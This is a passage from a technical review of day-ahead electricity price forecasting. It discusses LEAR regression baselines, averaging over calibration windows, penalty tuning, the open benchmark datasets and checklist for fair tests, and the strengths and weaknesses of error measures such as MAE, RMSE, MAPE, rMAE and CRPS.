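| Belgium | 6.924 | 6.798 | 6.594 | 6.634 | 6.140 | 7% |
| France | 4.681 | 4.575 | 4.250 | 4.378 | 3.980 | 6% |
| Germany | 4.283 | 4.180 | 3.930 | 3.988 | 3.609 | 8% |

The average wins in every market. In PJM, the short windows did about 12% worse than the long ones, and including them still helped.

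Averaging helps because the models often err in different directions. Suppose the price turns out to be €175, a model fitted on a long window forecasts €150, and one fitted on a short window forecasts €190. Their errors are €25 and €15, but the average forecast of €170 is only €5 off. For any hour, the error of the average forecast can't exceed the models' average error, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts fall on both sides of the actual price. Forecasts from models fitted on nearly identical data rarely fall on opposite sides of it, so averaging just the 3-year and 4-year models would help little.

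A long window makes a model slow to adapt when the market changes, as Sgarlato notes. Gandhi and Burger estimate that the effect of wind on German prices doubled between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, so a 4-year window ending on 2 December 2026 would consist mostly of days on which wind mattered less. An 8-week window would begin in early October and reflect only recent, high gas prices. But it would contain no Christmas, no summer and few cold spells without wind, whereas the 4-year window would include four winters. With the 8-week window, the model would also have only 49 days from which to estimate its coefficients.

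Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron introduced this kind of averaging to the field in *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (2019). According to Lago and colleagues, the original calibration-window studies got their best results by combining a few short windows of one to four months with a few long ones of about two years. These averages significantly outperformed even the best single window chosen in hindsight. Nobody had yet shown that the benefit extended from small regressions to models as large as LEAR. The results from the five markets above show that it does, at least for the years they cover.

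Some later studies drop the short windows. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) combines four LEAR models fitted on 457 to 730 days, and *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses a two-year training window. The published average is strong partly because it includes short windows, which these baselines lack.

### Tuning a model with one setting

LEAR has only its penalty to tune, whereas a neural network has its size, learning rate and many other settings. Each regression can have its own penalty, chosen again each day as new data arrive. With 24 hours and four windows, that makes 96 penalties a day and nearly 70,000 over a two-year test.

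A poorly chosen penalty can make a large LASSO model less accurate than a small model with no penalty. Uniejewski fitted the same large LASSO regressions with penalties chosen in two ways. With cross-validation, the root mean square error was 11.94 in Germany and 9.39 in Spain. With the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it was 17.74 and 12.63, worse than a 17-input expert model with no penalty. A results table would list both versions only as LASSO, without showing how the penalty was chosen.

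Choosing the penalty only once requires the least computation. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron tried 34 values on 91 days of validation data, picked the one that worked best across all hours, and kept it for a test period of up to two years. They acknowledged that choosing again at every step would probably work better. *Electricity Price Forecasting* reports that re-selecting the penalty daily improves LEAR's accuracy but takes longer to compute.

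Cross-validation tests each candidate penalty on data left out of the fit. In the seven-fold version, the software divides the calibration window into seven parts, fits the model on six, scores it on the seventh, and repeats until it has used each part once for scoring. This is reliable but slow, because with 100 candidate penalties, four calibration windows and 24 hours of the day to forecast, one day's forecast would take 67,200 fits.

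Information criteria avoid the repeated fitting by scoring each candidate on the full window and adding a charge for complexity. For a regression with k nonzero coefficients, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is usually

$$\text{AIC} = n \log\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

BIC replaces 2k with k log n. On two years of data, log n is about 6.6, so the penalty for each input is more than three times as large. BIC may therefore remove inputs that a large price model needs, though Uniejewski's results do not show that this is what went wrong.

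Lago and colleagues first use least-angle regression (LARS) to compute the LASSO solutions for all penalties in a single pass, and choose a penalty by AIC. They then keep only that penalty and refit the model by coordinate descent. In their trials, LARS alone was not accurate enough, whether they chose the penalty by AIC or by cross-validation. The hybrid method performed about as well as coordinate descent with cross-validation and took about a tenth of the computation.

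Lipiecki and Weron instead choose the penalty by seven-fold cross-validation at each refit, citing Uniejewski's recommendation. They describe the original implementation as a faster but less accurate LASSO based on LARS, but that description fits the hybrid Lago and colleagues adopted less well than the LARS-only variants they rejected. Uniejewski compares cross-validation with BIC and includes neither AIC nor the hybrid, so that evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. Lago and colleagues give no figures for their claim that the hybrid performs equally well.

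Nobody has published a direct comparison that would settle this. Cross-validation is the safer choice when time allows, and the case against BIC is strong. But there is no good evidence that the hybrid makes LEAR a weak baseline, and recent work still uses it. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), which studies the Australian market, chooses the penalty by AIC and averages the four original windows.

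With the hybrid method, refitting one LEAR model takes 1 to 10 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and refitting all four for the average takes 20 to 25 seconds. A two-year test of the average with daily refitting therefore takes four to five hours. Cross-validation by coordinate descent raises the computation time to the same order of magnitude as refitting the DNN, which takes minutes a day. That is still manageable for a power company forecasting one auction, but more of a burden for a researcher testing many markets.

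### From LassoX to CING-LEAR

LEAR began in 2016 under the name LassoX. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron fitted a regression with 107 inputs to the last 365 days of data and compared nine versions of automatic selection and shrinkage. Plain least squares did poorly on the full set of inputs, and on British prices it was nearly as bad as the naive forecast. The LASSO did much better, and the best model overall was an elastic net close to it. *Efficient Forecasting of Electricity Spot Prices with Expert and LASSO Models* (Uniejewski and Weron, 2018) then combined LASSO regressions with four transformations of the prices.

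The model had changed considerably by the time Lago and colleagues gave it its present name. They dropped the daily minimum, maximum and average prices and added all 24 hourly values of the exogenous variables. The model now used the asinh instead of the logarithm, four windows instead of one, and a penalty that changed daily. Lipiecki and Weron have since added gas, coal, oil and carbon allowance prices. They also shortened the long windows to two and three years because they needed the fourth year of data for another purpose.

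The chosen method, conformal prediction, turns LEAR's single number into a probability distribution. It uses the model's errors over the past year to estimate how far the next forecast may miss. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists two alternatives. Quantile regression averaging combines several LEAR forecasts into estimates such as the price that the market will exceed only one time in ten. A GARCH model predicts when errors will be large from the size of recent errors.

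The most striking accuracy figure for a LEAR variant is that of CING-LEAR, from a paper by Wang, Ji, Mansouri and Ezzat that was under review in 2026. CING-LEAR uses a multivariate group LASSO, which keeps or drops related coefficients as a set, whereas the ordinary LASSO keeps or drops each one separately. Pan and Ezzat report an MAE of 4.20 for CING-LEAR and 5.02 for standard LEAR, a reduction of 16%.

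If that result held elsewhere, CING-LEAR would be a much stronger baseline for neural networks than the present one. But the figure comes from one dataset and one test year, and Ezzat co-wrote both papers. Pan and Ezzat also trained the electricity-specific models on two years of data and do not mention averaging over several windows. Since averaging reduced LEAR's error by 3% to 11% in the five markets above, the gap might be smaller against the full baseline.

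### What a penalised linear model misses

LEAR gives each input one coefficient per hour, so it cannot directly represent that gas prices matter more when there is little wind. It partly compensates by fitting a separate regression for each hour, which lets wind have a different effect at noon than at 18:00, and by using short calibration windows, which let the effect change over the year.

The asinh transformation also makes the relationship between inputs and prices nonlinear. With the scaling used earlier, a fall in wind that raises the transformed price by 0.1 adds about €5 to a price of €100 but about €34 to a price of €400. Real scarcity has a similar effect, since losing a gigawatt of wind raises the price more when the market is already tight. However, the asinh curve has a fixed shape, whereas a neural network can fit the shape to the data.

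Forecasters can also put the nonlinearity into the inputs. Sgarlato forecast demand and renewable output from the weather, estimated a supply curve from past prices, and read the price off that curve. Combining this method with a purely statistical LEAR gave the clearest improvements, mainly for the first day ahead, although the test covered only seven months of the European energy crisis. Ben Amor, Möbius and Müsgens (2024), in *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach*, simulated the German market from power plant costs and technical limits, and used the simulated price as an extra input. This input improved every statistical or neural model that already performed reasonably well. With it, a linear model can capture scarcity effects that it would miss with demand and wind alone.

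LEAR's other limit is that it minimises squared errors, which pushes its forecasts towards the mean of the possible prices, whereas forecasting the median minimises the MAE. If the price in a given hour is €50 nine times out of ten and €550 the tenth time, the median is €50 and the mean is €100. Always forecasting the median gives an MAE of €50, and always forecasting the mean gives €90. The DNN, by contrast, is trained to minimise absolute errors, the same measure later used to evaluate it.

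The handicap is smaller than this example suggests, because LEAR averages transformed prices. With the scaling used earlier, the mean of the transformed prices converts back to about €67, much nearer the median. Lago and colleagues add that a penalised regression aimed at the median would take longer to fit and reduce MAE only slightly. The choice of measure still matters somewhat. Their averaged LEAR lost to the averaged networks in all five markets by MAE, but beat them in Belgium and France by root mean square error.

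## Data, splits and refitting: the rules of a fair test

A well-built LEAR model can still lose to a mediocre network if the test favours the network. For example, a researcher might test on only four weeks that suit the network, or refit the network every day and LEAR only once. To prevent such choices, Lago and colleagues published a protocol with shared data, ready-made baselines and a 13-point checklist.

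### Five markets, six years each

Lago and colleagues wanted data that covered several markets, went back far enough to leave one or two years for testing, and was recent enough that wind and solar power already affected prices. Each of their five benchmark datasets contains 2,184 days of hourly prices and two exogenous variables, both of them forecasts available the day before delivery. The last 728 days, or 104 weeks, are the test period.

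| Market | Data | Test period starts | Exogenous variables | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 1 Jan 2013 to 24 Dec 2018 | 27 Dec 2016 | Demand; wind output | Few spikes, none negative |
| PJM (a zone in Illinois) | 1 Jan 2013 to 24 Dec 2018 | 27 Dec 2016 | Demand in the whole system; demand in the zone | Frequent spikes |
| Belgium | 9 Jan 2011 to 31 Dec 2016 | 4 Jan 2015 | French demand; French generation | Frequent spikes, hard to predict |
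| France | 9 Jan 2011 to 31 Dec 2016 | 4 Jan 2015 | Demand; generation | Frequent spikes |
| Germany | 9 Jan 2012 to 31 Dec 2017 | 4 Jan 2016 | Demand in one grid operator's area; wind and solar output | Most negative prices, fewer spikes |

A "year" in these datasets has 364 days, exactly 52 weeks, so each day of the week counts equally in the score. The Belgian dataset uses French demand and generation as inputs because an earlier study had found them to be the best predictors of Belgian prices. Anyone can download the files from the Zenodo repository under the title *Open-access benchmark dataset for day-ahead electricity prices*.

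The free Python library epftoolbox includes the same data, along with LEAR, the DNN, ready-made forecasts from both models, error measures and two significance tests. *A Transformer approach for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2024) used the library to test a new model, citing unfair comparisons in earlier work.

### The 13 points

Lago and colleagues wrote the checklist mainly for reviewers of new papers. In roughly the order in which an evaluator would apply them, the requirements are:

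| | Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Openly available data | Nobody can repeat the test or enter another model |
| 2 | Several markets | A model that suits one market passes for a better model in general |
| 3 | At least a year of test data | A lucky or hand-picked stretch decides the result |
| 4 | Test period last in time, with no overlap | The model learns from days later than those it forecasts |
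| 5 | Exact split and dates stated | Readers cannot check for overlap |
| 6 | Hyperparameters chosen on separate validation data | The settings fit the test data |
| 7 | All inputs stated | Nobody can rebuild the model |
| 8 | Daily recalibration | Models forecast from outdated data |
| 9 | Comparison with the best open models | The new model only beats a weak baseline |
| 10 | Up-to-date, free software for the baselines | Old software handicaps the competition |
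| 11 | Computation time compared | A tiny gain at 100 times the cost looks like progress |
| 12 | rMAE among the error measures | Errors from different markets are hard to compare |
| 13 | A significance test | A chance difference passes for a real one |

### Why four weeks are not enough

Many of the papers that Lago and colleagues reviewed tested models on four weeks, one from each season. This makes cherry-picking easy. With 13 weeks in a season, there are 28,561 possible combinations, and a model that handles spikes badly will do well on some of them.

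An honest random choice of one test week per season also has problems. A single week rarely represents its season, since one winter week may be windy and the next still. The test will also usually miss rare events, such as several power plants being down for maintenance at once. If only one winter week contains such an event, the test has a 1 in 13 chance of including it. If it does, that week makes up a quarter of the score, compared with 1/52 in a full-year test.

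Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least a year, but later results suggest that even a year can be too short. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested LEAR and the DNN on three years of German prices. The DNN's MAE was 17% lower than LEAR's from January to August 2021 and 9% lower during the price crisis, from September 2021 to mid-January 2023, but 4% higher in the year after that. A study of that last year alone would have met the recommended minimum and ranked LEAR ahead of the DNN.

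The DNN's settings may explain the reversal. El Mahtout and Ziel apparently chose them once, on data from before the test, so by 2023 they were more than two years old and predated the crisis. A long test can reveal this problem, which a power company would also face.

Testing on several markets guards against luck in the choice of market. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025), which applies explanation methods to the toolbox's DNN, reports that prices had a standard deviation of $23 in the PJM data and €9.80 in the Nord Pool data. In Lago and colleagues' results, averaged DNNs beat averaged LEAR models by 8% in PJM but by 2% in France, so testing on just one of these markets would give a misleading idea of the advantage elsewhere.

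### Which days a model may see

Suppose the task is to forecast Nord Pool prices for 15 February 2017, on the morning of 14 February. The protocol allows each model the following data:

| Use | Days |
|---|---|
| Trying out DNN hyperparameters: training | 1 Jan 2013 to 7 Mar 2016 |
| Trying out DNN hyperparameters: validation | 8 Mar to 26 Dec 2016 |
| Final fit of the DNN | 20 Feb 2013 to 14 Feb 2017 |
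| Final fit of the four LEAR models | From 20 Feb 2013, 19 Feb 2014, 23 Nov 2016 or 21 Dec 2016, always to 14 Feb 2017 |
| Past prices as inputs | 8, 12, 13 and 14 Feb 2017 |
| Demand and wind forecasts as inputs | 8, 14 and 15 Feb 2017 |

The test period began on 27 December, so the final fits include 50 test days, which is legitimate because the prices for those days were already public. By contrast, the DNN's hyperparameters depend only on data from before 27 December and stay fixed for the two years.

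To choose hyperparameters, the DNN is validated on the last 42 weeks before the test period. The final fit instead sets aside 42 weeks drawn at random from the last 208 and uses them only to decide when to stop training. If it always set aside the latest 42 weeks, the network's newest training data would be almost a year old.

Drawing the test days at random is a serious error, and Lago and colleagues cite four studies that made it. If a researcher tests a model on the first week of December and trains it on the surrounding weeks, the model can learn from mid-December how electricity prices respond to that month's gas prices, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Some test prices also enter the training data directly, because the first training day after the test week uses the previous day's prices as inputs.

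Tuning on the test data is harder to spot. Lago and colleagues cite six studies that chose hyperparameters by their test results, for example by trying different numbers of neurons and keeping whichever did best. The gain can be considerable, since the best of the four Nord Pool networks described earlier had an error almost 6% below their average. Trying hundreds of settings gives an author more chances to get a low error by luck.

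Even a correct split cannot prevent every leak. A data file normally holds one demand forecast for each hour. If the grid operator revised that forecast after the auction and the file contains the revision, the model receives information that bidders did not have. *Hopformer* (2026), which uses the five datasets, notes that static files cannot show whether this happened and assumes that the forecasts were available in time. Such a leak would mostly favor models that use exogenous variables over those that use only prices. The test data may also be in a pretrained model's training data.

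### Daily refitting and its cost

Lago and colleagues object to fitting a model once and then testing it for a year or more, because forecasters in practice refit their models as new prices arrive. With a 52-week window and no refitting, the model for 15 February 2017 would use data up to 26 December 2016, and would still use the same data in December 2018.

The comparison is unfair when only one model is refitted on recent data. Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues (2022), in an overview subtitled *The Dawn of Machine Learning*, warn that researchers often fit the baseline just once while refitting their new model frequently. Part of the reported improvement then comes from fresher data.

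A large neural network can also be at a disadvantage if researchers train it only once and compare it with the ready-made LEAR forecasts, which come from models refitted every day. Refitting every model on the same schedule would solve this, as would reporting LEAR results both with and without refitting.

Daily refitting used to be slow. On Lago and colleagues' laptop, refitting four DNNs took 8 to 20 minutes, so a two-year test of the average of their forecasts took 4 to 10 days for each market, or three to seven weeks for all five.

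Refitting networks of this size now takes less computing time. El Mahtout and Ziel ran a single DNN through a two-year test on a 2020 MacBook in about four and a half hours for Germany and six for Spain, using a two-year calibration window instead of a four-year one. Lipiecki and Weron refitted four distributional networks, which output a probability distribution for each price, on every day of a five-year test in three markets, for a total of about 22,000 fits, excluding tuning.

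El Mahtout and Ziel also propose a shortcut for their own networks. Each day, training starts from the previous day's weights and runs briefly on a window of recent data. One of these networks completed the two-year German test in 39 seconds with an MAE of 12.39. Refitting it from scratch every day with tuned settings took 278 seconds and gave a slightly higher MAE of 12.78. The window must not be too short, because updating the network on only the newest day raised its MAE to 27.

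Lago and colleagues justify daily refitting as realistic but do not measure how much accuracy it adds. It would be useful to know whether weekly refitting is nearly as accurate for very large networks.

### Equal inputs

The checklist requires authors to state their inputs but not to give every model the same ones. This is a gap because a model with gas prices may beat one without them even if its design is no better. Lago and colleagues did let their own baselines, LEAR and the DNN, choose from the same inputs, except that the DNN receives the day of the week as a single number.

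El Mahtout and Ziel tried to follow the checklist and added gas, coal, oil and carbon prices to both baselines because their own models used them. But their models also received separate forecasts for solar, onshore wind and offshore wind, while the baselines received only the total. They tuned their models on two years of validation data, from January 2021 to January 2023, while the DNN used the toolbox's usual 42 weeks. Those weeks ran from late March 2022 to mid-January 2023 and included the worst of the crisis, so the settings chosen on them may have been poorly suited to the calmer test period.

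They consider the comparison fair because all models were tested on the same days. But their headline result, an MAE 14% to 17% below the DNN's, comes from comparing a weighted average of ten networks with a single DNN. One of their better single networks had an MAE 11% lower than the DNN's in Germany and 7% lower in Spain. The unequal tuning data may account for part of this still sizeable improvement.

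### How computation time counts

Lago and colleagues think a new model can be worth having without being the most accurate if it is quick to refit. They argue that a model that refits in seconds only needs to beat other fast models, such as LEAR, while one that takes minutes should beat the best available models, such as the DNN, which took 2 to 5 minutes.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model needing more than 30 to 60 minutes is unlikely to suit day-ahead markets. This seems too strict. The latest prices needed to refit the model for 15 February 2017 were public by the afternoon of 13 February, so a power company could have trained the model overnight. Only the price forecast had to wait for the latest demand and wind forecasts, and producing it is much faster than fitting the model.

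Slow models are a problem for researchers, though, because at 30 minutes per refit, a two-year test on all five datasets would take one computer 76 days.

### Data that end before the crisis

The most recent of the five datasets ends in December 2018, before the price crisis of 2021 and 2022 and the later growth in negative prices. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* uses data that end in 2016, in which strongly negative prices occurred only once in France and Belgium.

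The size of the errors shows how much has changed. The four DNNs of Lago and colleagues had MAEs of €3.60 to €3.77 in Germany in 2016 and 2017, while El Mahtout and Ziel's DNN had an MAE of €13.95 from January 2023 to January 2025. The studies used different inputs and calibration windows, but these are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

Newer German data contain more than one change of regime. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* covers October 2018 to November 2024. Negative prices occurred regularly in that period, except between mid-2021 and December 2022, when they almost disappeared and there were very large spikes. The crisis also differed between markets. According to *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the average price in New England clearly rose, but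 outliers there were not much larger than before.

A model's success on the old datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would cope with current prices. Researchers in the field have responded by collecting newer data:

- Hornek and colleagues tested on 2024 in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium.
- El Mahtout and Ziel tested on 2023 and 2024 in Germany and Spain.
- Lipiecki and Weron tested on 2021 to 2025 in Germany, Poland and Spain.
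- *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) includes 2022 in its test period, noting that this makes forecasting harder.

This solves the problem of old data, but the first three studies use different combinations of markets and years, so a reader cannot compare their errors directly. The shared datasets were meant to make such comparisons possible.

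Lipiecki and Weron's design is the closest to an updated protocol. It uses public price data from before, during and after the crisis, and it keeps daily refitting. They choose the network's hyperparameters again at the start of each year, using the previous year for evaluation, so the settings never become as outdated as those in El Mahtout and Ziel's three-year test. However, the design covers three markets instead of the original five, and all three are in Europe.

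### Same datasets, different tests

Machine learning researchers still use the original datasets, but many no longer use the original test period. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* kept the two-year test dates in 2021. *XMatch* (2026) and *SLiDE* (2026) instead use the first 70% of the data for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. That leaves about 437 test days, which satisfies the one-year rule, but the extra ten weeks mean that late autumn and early winter count twice.

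Both of these papers at least give the models the exogenous variables for the day being forecast. *NeoResearch* (2026), which also splits the data 70/10/20, provides only past values of these variables, as the TimeXer paper did. *It's TIME* (2026), a new general benchmark, discards the exogenous variables.

Some of the newest papers use far less data. *CastFSR* (2026) keeps only the last 604 days of each dataset, partly because running large language models is expensive. Its test covers 119 days, from late August or early September to the end of December. *JudgeCast* (2026) and *MemCast* (2026) use the same amount of data and test on about 120 days. These tests include no spring, almost no summer and only the start of winter.

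The results in these papers are not comparable, even though all the data come from the same source. Lago and colleagues' published errors for LEAR and the DNN cover all 728 days, so they cannot be compared with an error for 120 autumn days. As with TimeXer, the ready-made forecasts cover these shorter test periods completely and would have allowed a direct comparison.

### A successor to the toolbox

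The original datasets have not been extended. The library has a successor, but only in an early version. The project page, epftoolbox2's *Energy Price Forecasting Toolbox 2*, describes a complete rewrite that downloads European prices, demand and generation from the platform of ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, and adds weather forecasts and holidays. epftoolbox2's *Introduction* presents the rewrite as a continuation of the original project.

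It is not yet a replacement. Its feature list includes only two models, ordinary least squares and a LASSO regression tuned by cross-validation, and one error measure, MAE. It lists neither the DNN nor a significance test. Downloading current data keeps a study up to date, but two researchers will test on the same days only if they agree on the markets and dates. A fixed set of recent files that included LEAR and DNN forecasts would be more useful for comparing models.

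### How many papers follow the rules

No one seems to have systematically counted how many papers since 2021 meet the checklist, but individual examples show that it has had some influence. Ben Amor and colleagues chose a two-year test period because Lago and colleagues recommended it. El Mahtout and Ziel added a test on the old PJM dataset to meet the one point on the checklist their study had not yet met, and again found their model more accurate than the DNN.

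Lipiecki and Weron open with a review of five earlier studies on pretrained models, which gives a rough idea of how common the remaining faults are. Four tested on a single year and the fifth on less than half a year. Three covered more than one market, and two included baselines designed for electricity prices. Only the study by Marchesi and colleagues combined a full year, several markets and such a baseline. Five studies on one topic are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, but all of them appeared after the checklist, the datasets and the toolbox were freely available.

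## Measuring forecast error and economic value

The ranking of two models can reverse when the researcher switches to a different error measure, even if both were tested on the same days with the same inputs and refitting schedule. Some measures are bad for electricity prices. The others measure different qualities, so the right choice depends on who will use the forecast.

### Six measures and one awkward hour

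The two most common measures average the errors over all N hours of the test period. With $p_t$ for the price in hour t and $\hat{p}_t$ for its forecast, the mean absolute error and the root mean square error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} |p_t - \hat{p}_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (p_t - \hat{p}_t)^2}$$

One miss of €100 adds as much to the MAE as ten misses of €10, but ten times as much to the sum inside the RMSE. Both measures are in euros per megawatt-hour, so they tend to be larger in markets with higher or more volatile prices. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and its symmetric version (sMAPE) try to remove this effect by dividing each error by the size of the price:

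$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{|p_t - \hat{p}_t|}{|p_t|}, \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{2\,|p_t - \hat{p}_t|}{|p_t| + |\hat{p}_t|}$$

The last two measures divide the MAE by the error of a naive forecast, here the price 168 hours earlier. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes the naive error from the n hours of training data, and the relative MAE (rMAE) takes it from the test period:

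$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{training}} |p_i - p_{i-168}|}, \qquad \text{rMAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{test}} |p_t - p_{t-168}|}$$

An invented day, shortened to four hours, shows how they behave. Solar power pushes the price at 13:00 down to €1.

| | 03:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 | 22:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Naive forecast | 80 | 21 | 170 | 110 |
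| Model A | 95 | 4 | 190 | 95 |
| Model B | 75 | 2 | 150 | 75 |

Model A is 5% too low in three of the hours and €3 too high at 13:00. Model B is 25% too low in the same three hours and €1 too high at 13:00.

| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | sMAPE | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 20.00 | 21.2 | 511% | 57% | 1 |
| Model A | 5.75 | 6.3 | 79% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Model B | 25.25 | 30.6 | 44% | 38% | 1.26 |

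Model B's MAE is more than four times model A's and higher than the MAE from copying last week's prices, but its MAPE is the lowest of the three. The 13:00 hour alone causes this, because a €3 error on a €1 price counts as 300%. If the price had been €0.10, model A's MAPE would have risen to 979%, while its MAE would have barely changed. MAPE is undefined when the price is zero.

The sMAPE is less extreme, since no hour can contribute more than 200%. But it reaches that maximum whenever the forecast and the price have opposite signs, however small the error. A forecast of €1 for a price of −€1 gets the same score as a forecast of €50 for a price of −€100.

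### What happened with German prices

Lago and colleagues reported all these measures except MASE for their models. In Germany, where the test period of 2016 and 2017 had many negative and near-zero prices, the MAPE of the eight single models ranged from 83% to 133%, while their sMAPE stayed between 15% and 17%. In the other four markets, no single model had a MAPE above 33%.

| German forecasts | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
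|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four DNNs | 3.441 | 95.8% | 14.2% |
| Second DNN | 3.633 | 83.1% | 15.1% |
| Third DNN | 3.605 | 100.6% | 14.7% |
| LEAR, 12 weeks | 4.180 | 115.6% | 16.3% |
| LEAR, 3 years | 3.930 | 123.4% | 16.8% |

The second DNN beats the average of the four networks on MAPE, but the average ranks first on the other two measures. Nord Pool, which had no negative prices, is the only one of the five markets where the best single model is the same by MAPE and MAE.

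Lago and colleagues consider sMAPE more reliable, though they warn that its distribution has an undefined mean and infinite variance. In their results for both Germany and Belgium, the LEAR model with a 12-week window has a lower sMAPE than the one with a 3-year window, but a higher MAE. A researcher who used sMAPE to choose a single LEAR baseline would therefore have picked a weaker one.

Lipiecki and Weron describe two recent studies of pretrained models that still report their gains in MAPE, one of them a reduction of up to 37.4%. Readers can infer little about the typical error in euros from such a figure if the test period includes prices near zero.

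### Why the naive error should come from the test period

MASE avoids the problem of near-zero prices, but its denominator depends on the training data. Suppose model A's training window covers a calm period in which the naive forecast's MAE was €10, while model B's covers a crisis in which the naive forecast's MAE was €50. On the invented day, model A then scores 0.58 and model B scores 0.51, so model B appears better even though its error is more than four times as large.

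MASE's dependence on the calibration window matters a lot in electricity price forecasting, where windows range from 8 weeks to 4 years. Daily refitting also moves the window, so the denominator changes from one day to the next. Lago and colleagues point out that MASE is undefined for the average of four LEAR models, because the average has no single calibration window.

The rMAE has none of these problems, since every model tested on the same days has the same denominator. It therefore ranks models within one market exactly as MAE does. Replacing the weekly naive forecast with a daily one would multiply every rMAE by the same factor without changing the ranking.

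The rMAE is more useful than the MAE for comparing markets. The averaged DNNs had a higher MAE in Germany (3.441) than in Nord Pool (1.667), but a lower rMAE (0.377 versus 0.403), so they did slightly better in Germany relative to the naive forecast. This doesn't necessarily mean German prices are easier to predict, because the rMAE can also be low when last week's prices predict this week's unusually poorly. rMAEs from different papers are also comparable only if the papers used the same naive forecast.

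### Absolute or squared errors

The choice between MAE and RMSE is harder. Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors because the cost of buying electricity is linear, so an error of €20 should count twice as much as an error of €10, whereas squaring the errors would make it count four times as much. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025), a study of German prices, instead uses RMSE as its main measure because MAE evaluates forecasts of the median, while market participants usually care about the mean.

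Linear costs arguably support the second position. In the earlier example, an hour had a median price of €50 and a mean of €100. A factory that uses one megawatt-hour in each of ten such hours should expect to pay about €1,000, but a budget based on the median would allow only €500. Because the bill is linear in the price, the expected bill depends on the mean price, and squared error rewards forecasting the mean.

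Other users have nonlinear costs. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes an entry in a forecasting and trading competition. The revenue lost from errors in the power forecast grew mainly with the square of the error, provided that the forecast of the price spread was accurate on average. The team therefore trained a separate power forecasting model on squared error for trading.

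Absolute error has a practical advantage over squared error, which the review *Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) notes is more sensitive to outliers. Electricity prices spike so much that a handful of days can determine which model has the lowest RMSE over a whole year.

LEAR minimises squared errors and the DNN minimises absolute errors, so the choice of metric can also make the comparison unfair. *Loss functions in regression models* (Serafin and Weron, 2025) cites the statistician Tilmann Gneiting's argument that forecasters can give the best forecast only if they know in advance how it will be scored. By that standard, MAE favours the DNN because it measures the same errors the DNN is trained to minimise.

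Lago and colleagues reply that their RMSE results are qualitatively the same. This is mostly true of the single models, where a DNN had the lowest RMSE in four of the five markets. The results for averaged forecasts are less consistent. In France, the DNNs' MAE was 2% lower than LEAR's, but LEAR's RMSE was 9% lower than theirs. The DNNs were more accurate in a typical hour but had larger errors in the worst hours, which a table with only one of the two measures would not show.

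Forecasts that give a whole distribution can supply a different point forecast for each error measure. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, score the median of each distribution by absolute error and its mean by squared error, because these are the values that minimise each expected error. Lipiecki and Weron use the median for both, which probably makes their RMSEs somewhat higher than necessary. For models that output one number, researchers should at least report both measures. The two often lead to similar conclusions. In *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, the best model had an RMSE 6.1% below that of its large linear baseline and an MAE 5.3% below.

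### Scoring a whole distribution

A probabilistic forecast, unlike a single forecast of €100, shows how likely a price of €150 is. It is usually a list of quantiles. If the 90% quantile is €150, the forecaster expects the price to stay below €150 nine times out of ten.

The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For the forecast $\hat{p}_q$ of the quantile at level q, it is

$$\text{PL}_q = \begin{cases} q\,(p - \hat{p}_q) & \text{if } p \ge \hat{p}_q \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{p}_q - p) & \text{if } p < \hat{p}_q \end{cases}$$

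If the forecast for the 90% quantile is €150, a price of €200 gives a pinball loss of 0.9 × 50, or €45, and a price of €100 gives a loss of 0.1 × 50, or €5. The loss is nine times as large when the price is above the forecast as when it is below it by the same amount, so the expected loss is lowest when the price has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast. At the 50% level, the loss is half the absolute error.

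The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the full distribution. If $F(y)$ is the forecast probability that the price will be at most y, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(y) - \mathbb{1}_{\{p \le y\}}\right)^2 dy \approx \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{PL}_{q_i}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the actual price is at most y and 0 otherwise. The approximation on the right is twice the average pinball loss over M evenly spaced levels, such as the 99 percentiles.

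When a forecast consists of equally likely scenarios, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the scenarios and the actual price, minus half the average distance between the scenarios themselves. Suppose the scenarios are €80, €100 and €150, and the actual price is €120. The average distance from the actual price is €30. The average distance between scenarios is about €31.11, taken over all nine ordered pairs, including each scenario paired with itself. Subtracting half of this from €30 gives a CRPS of about €14.44. If all three scenarios had been €100, the CRPS would have equaled the absolute error of €20.

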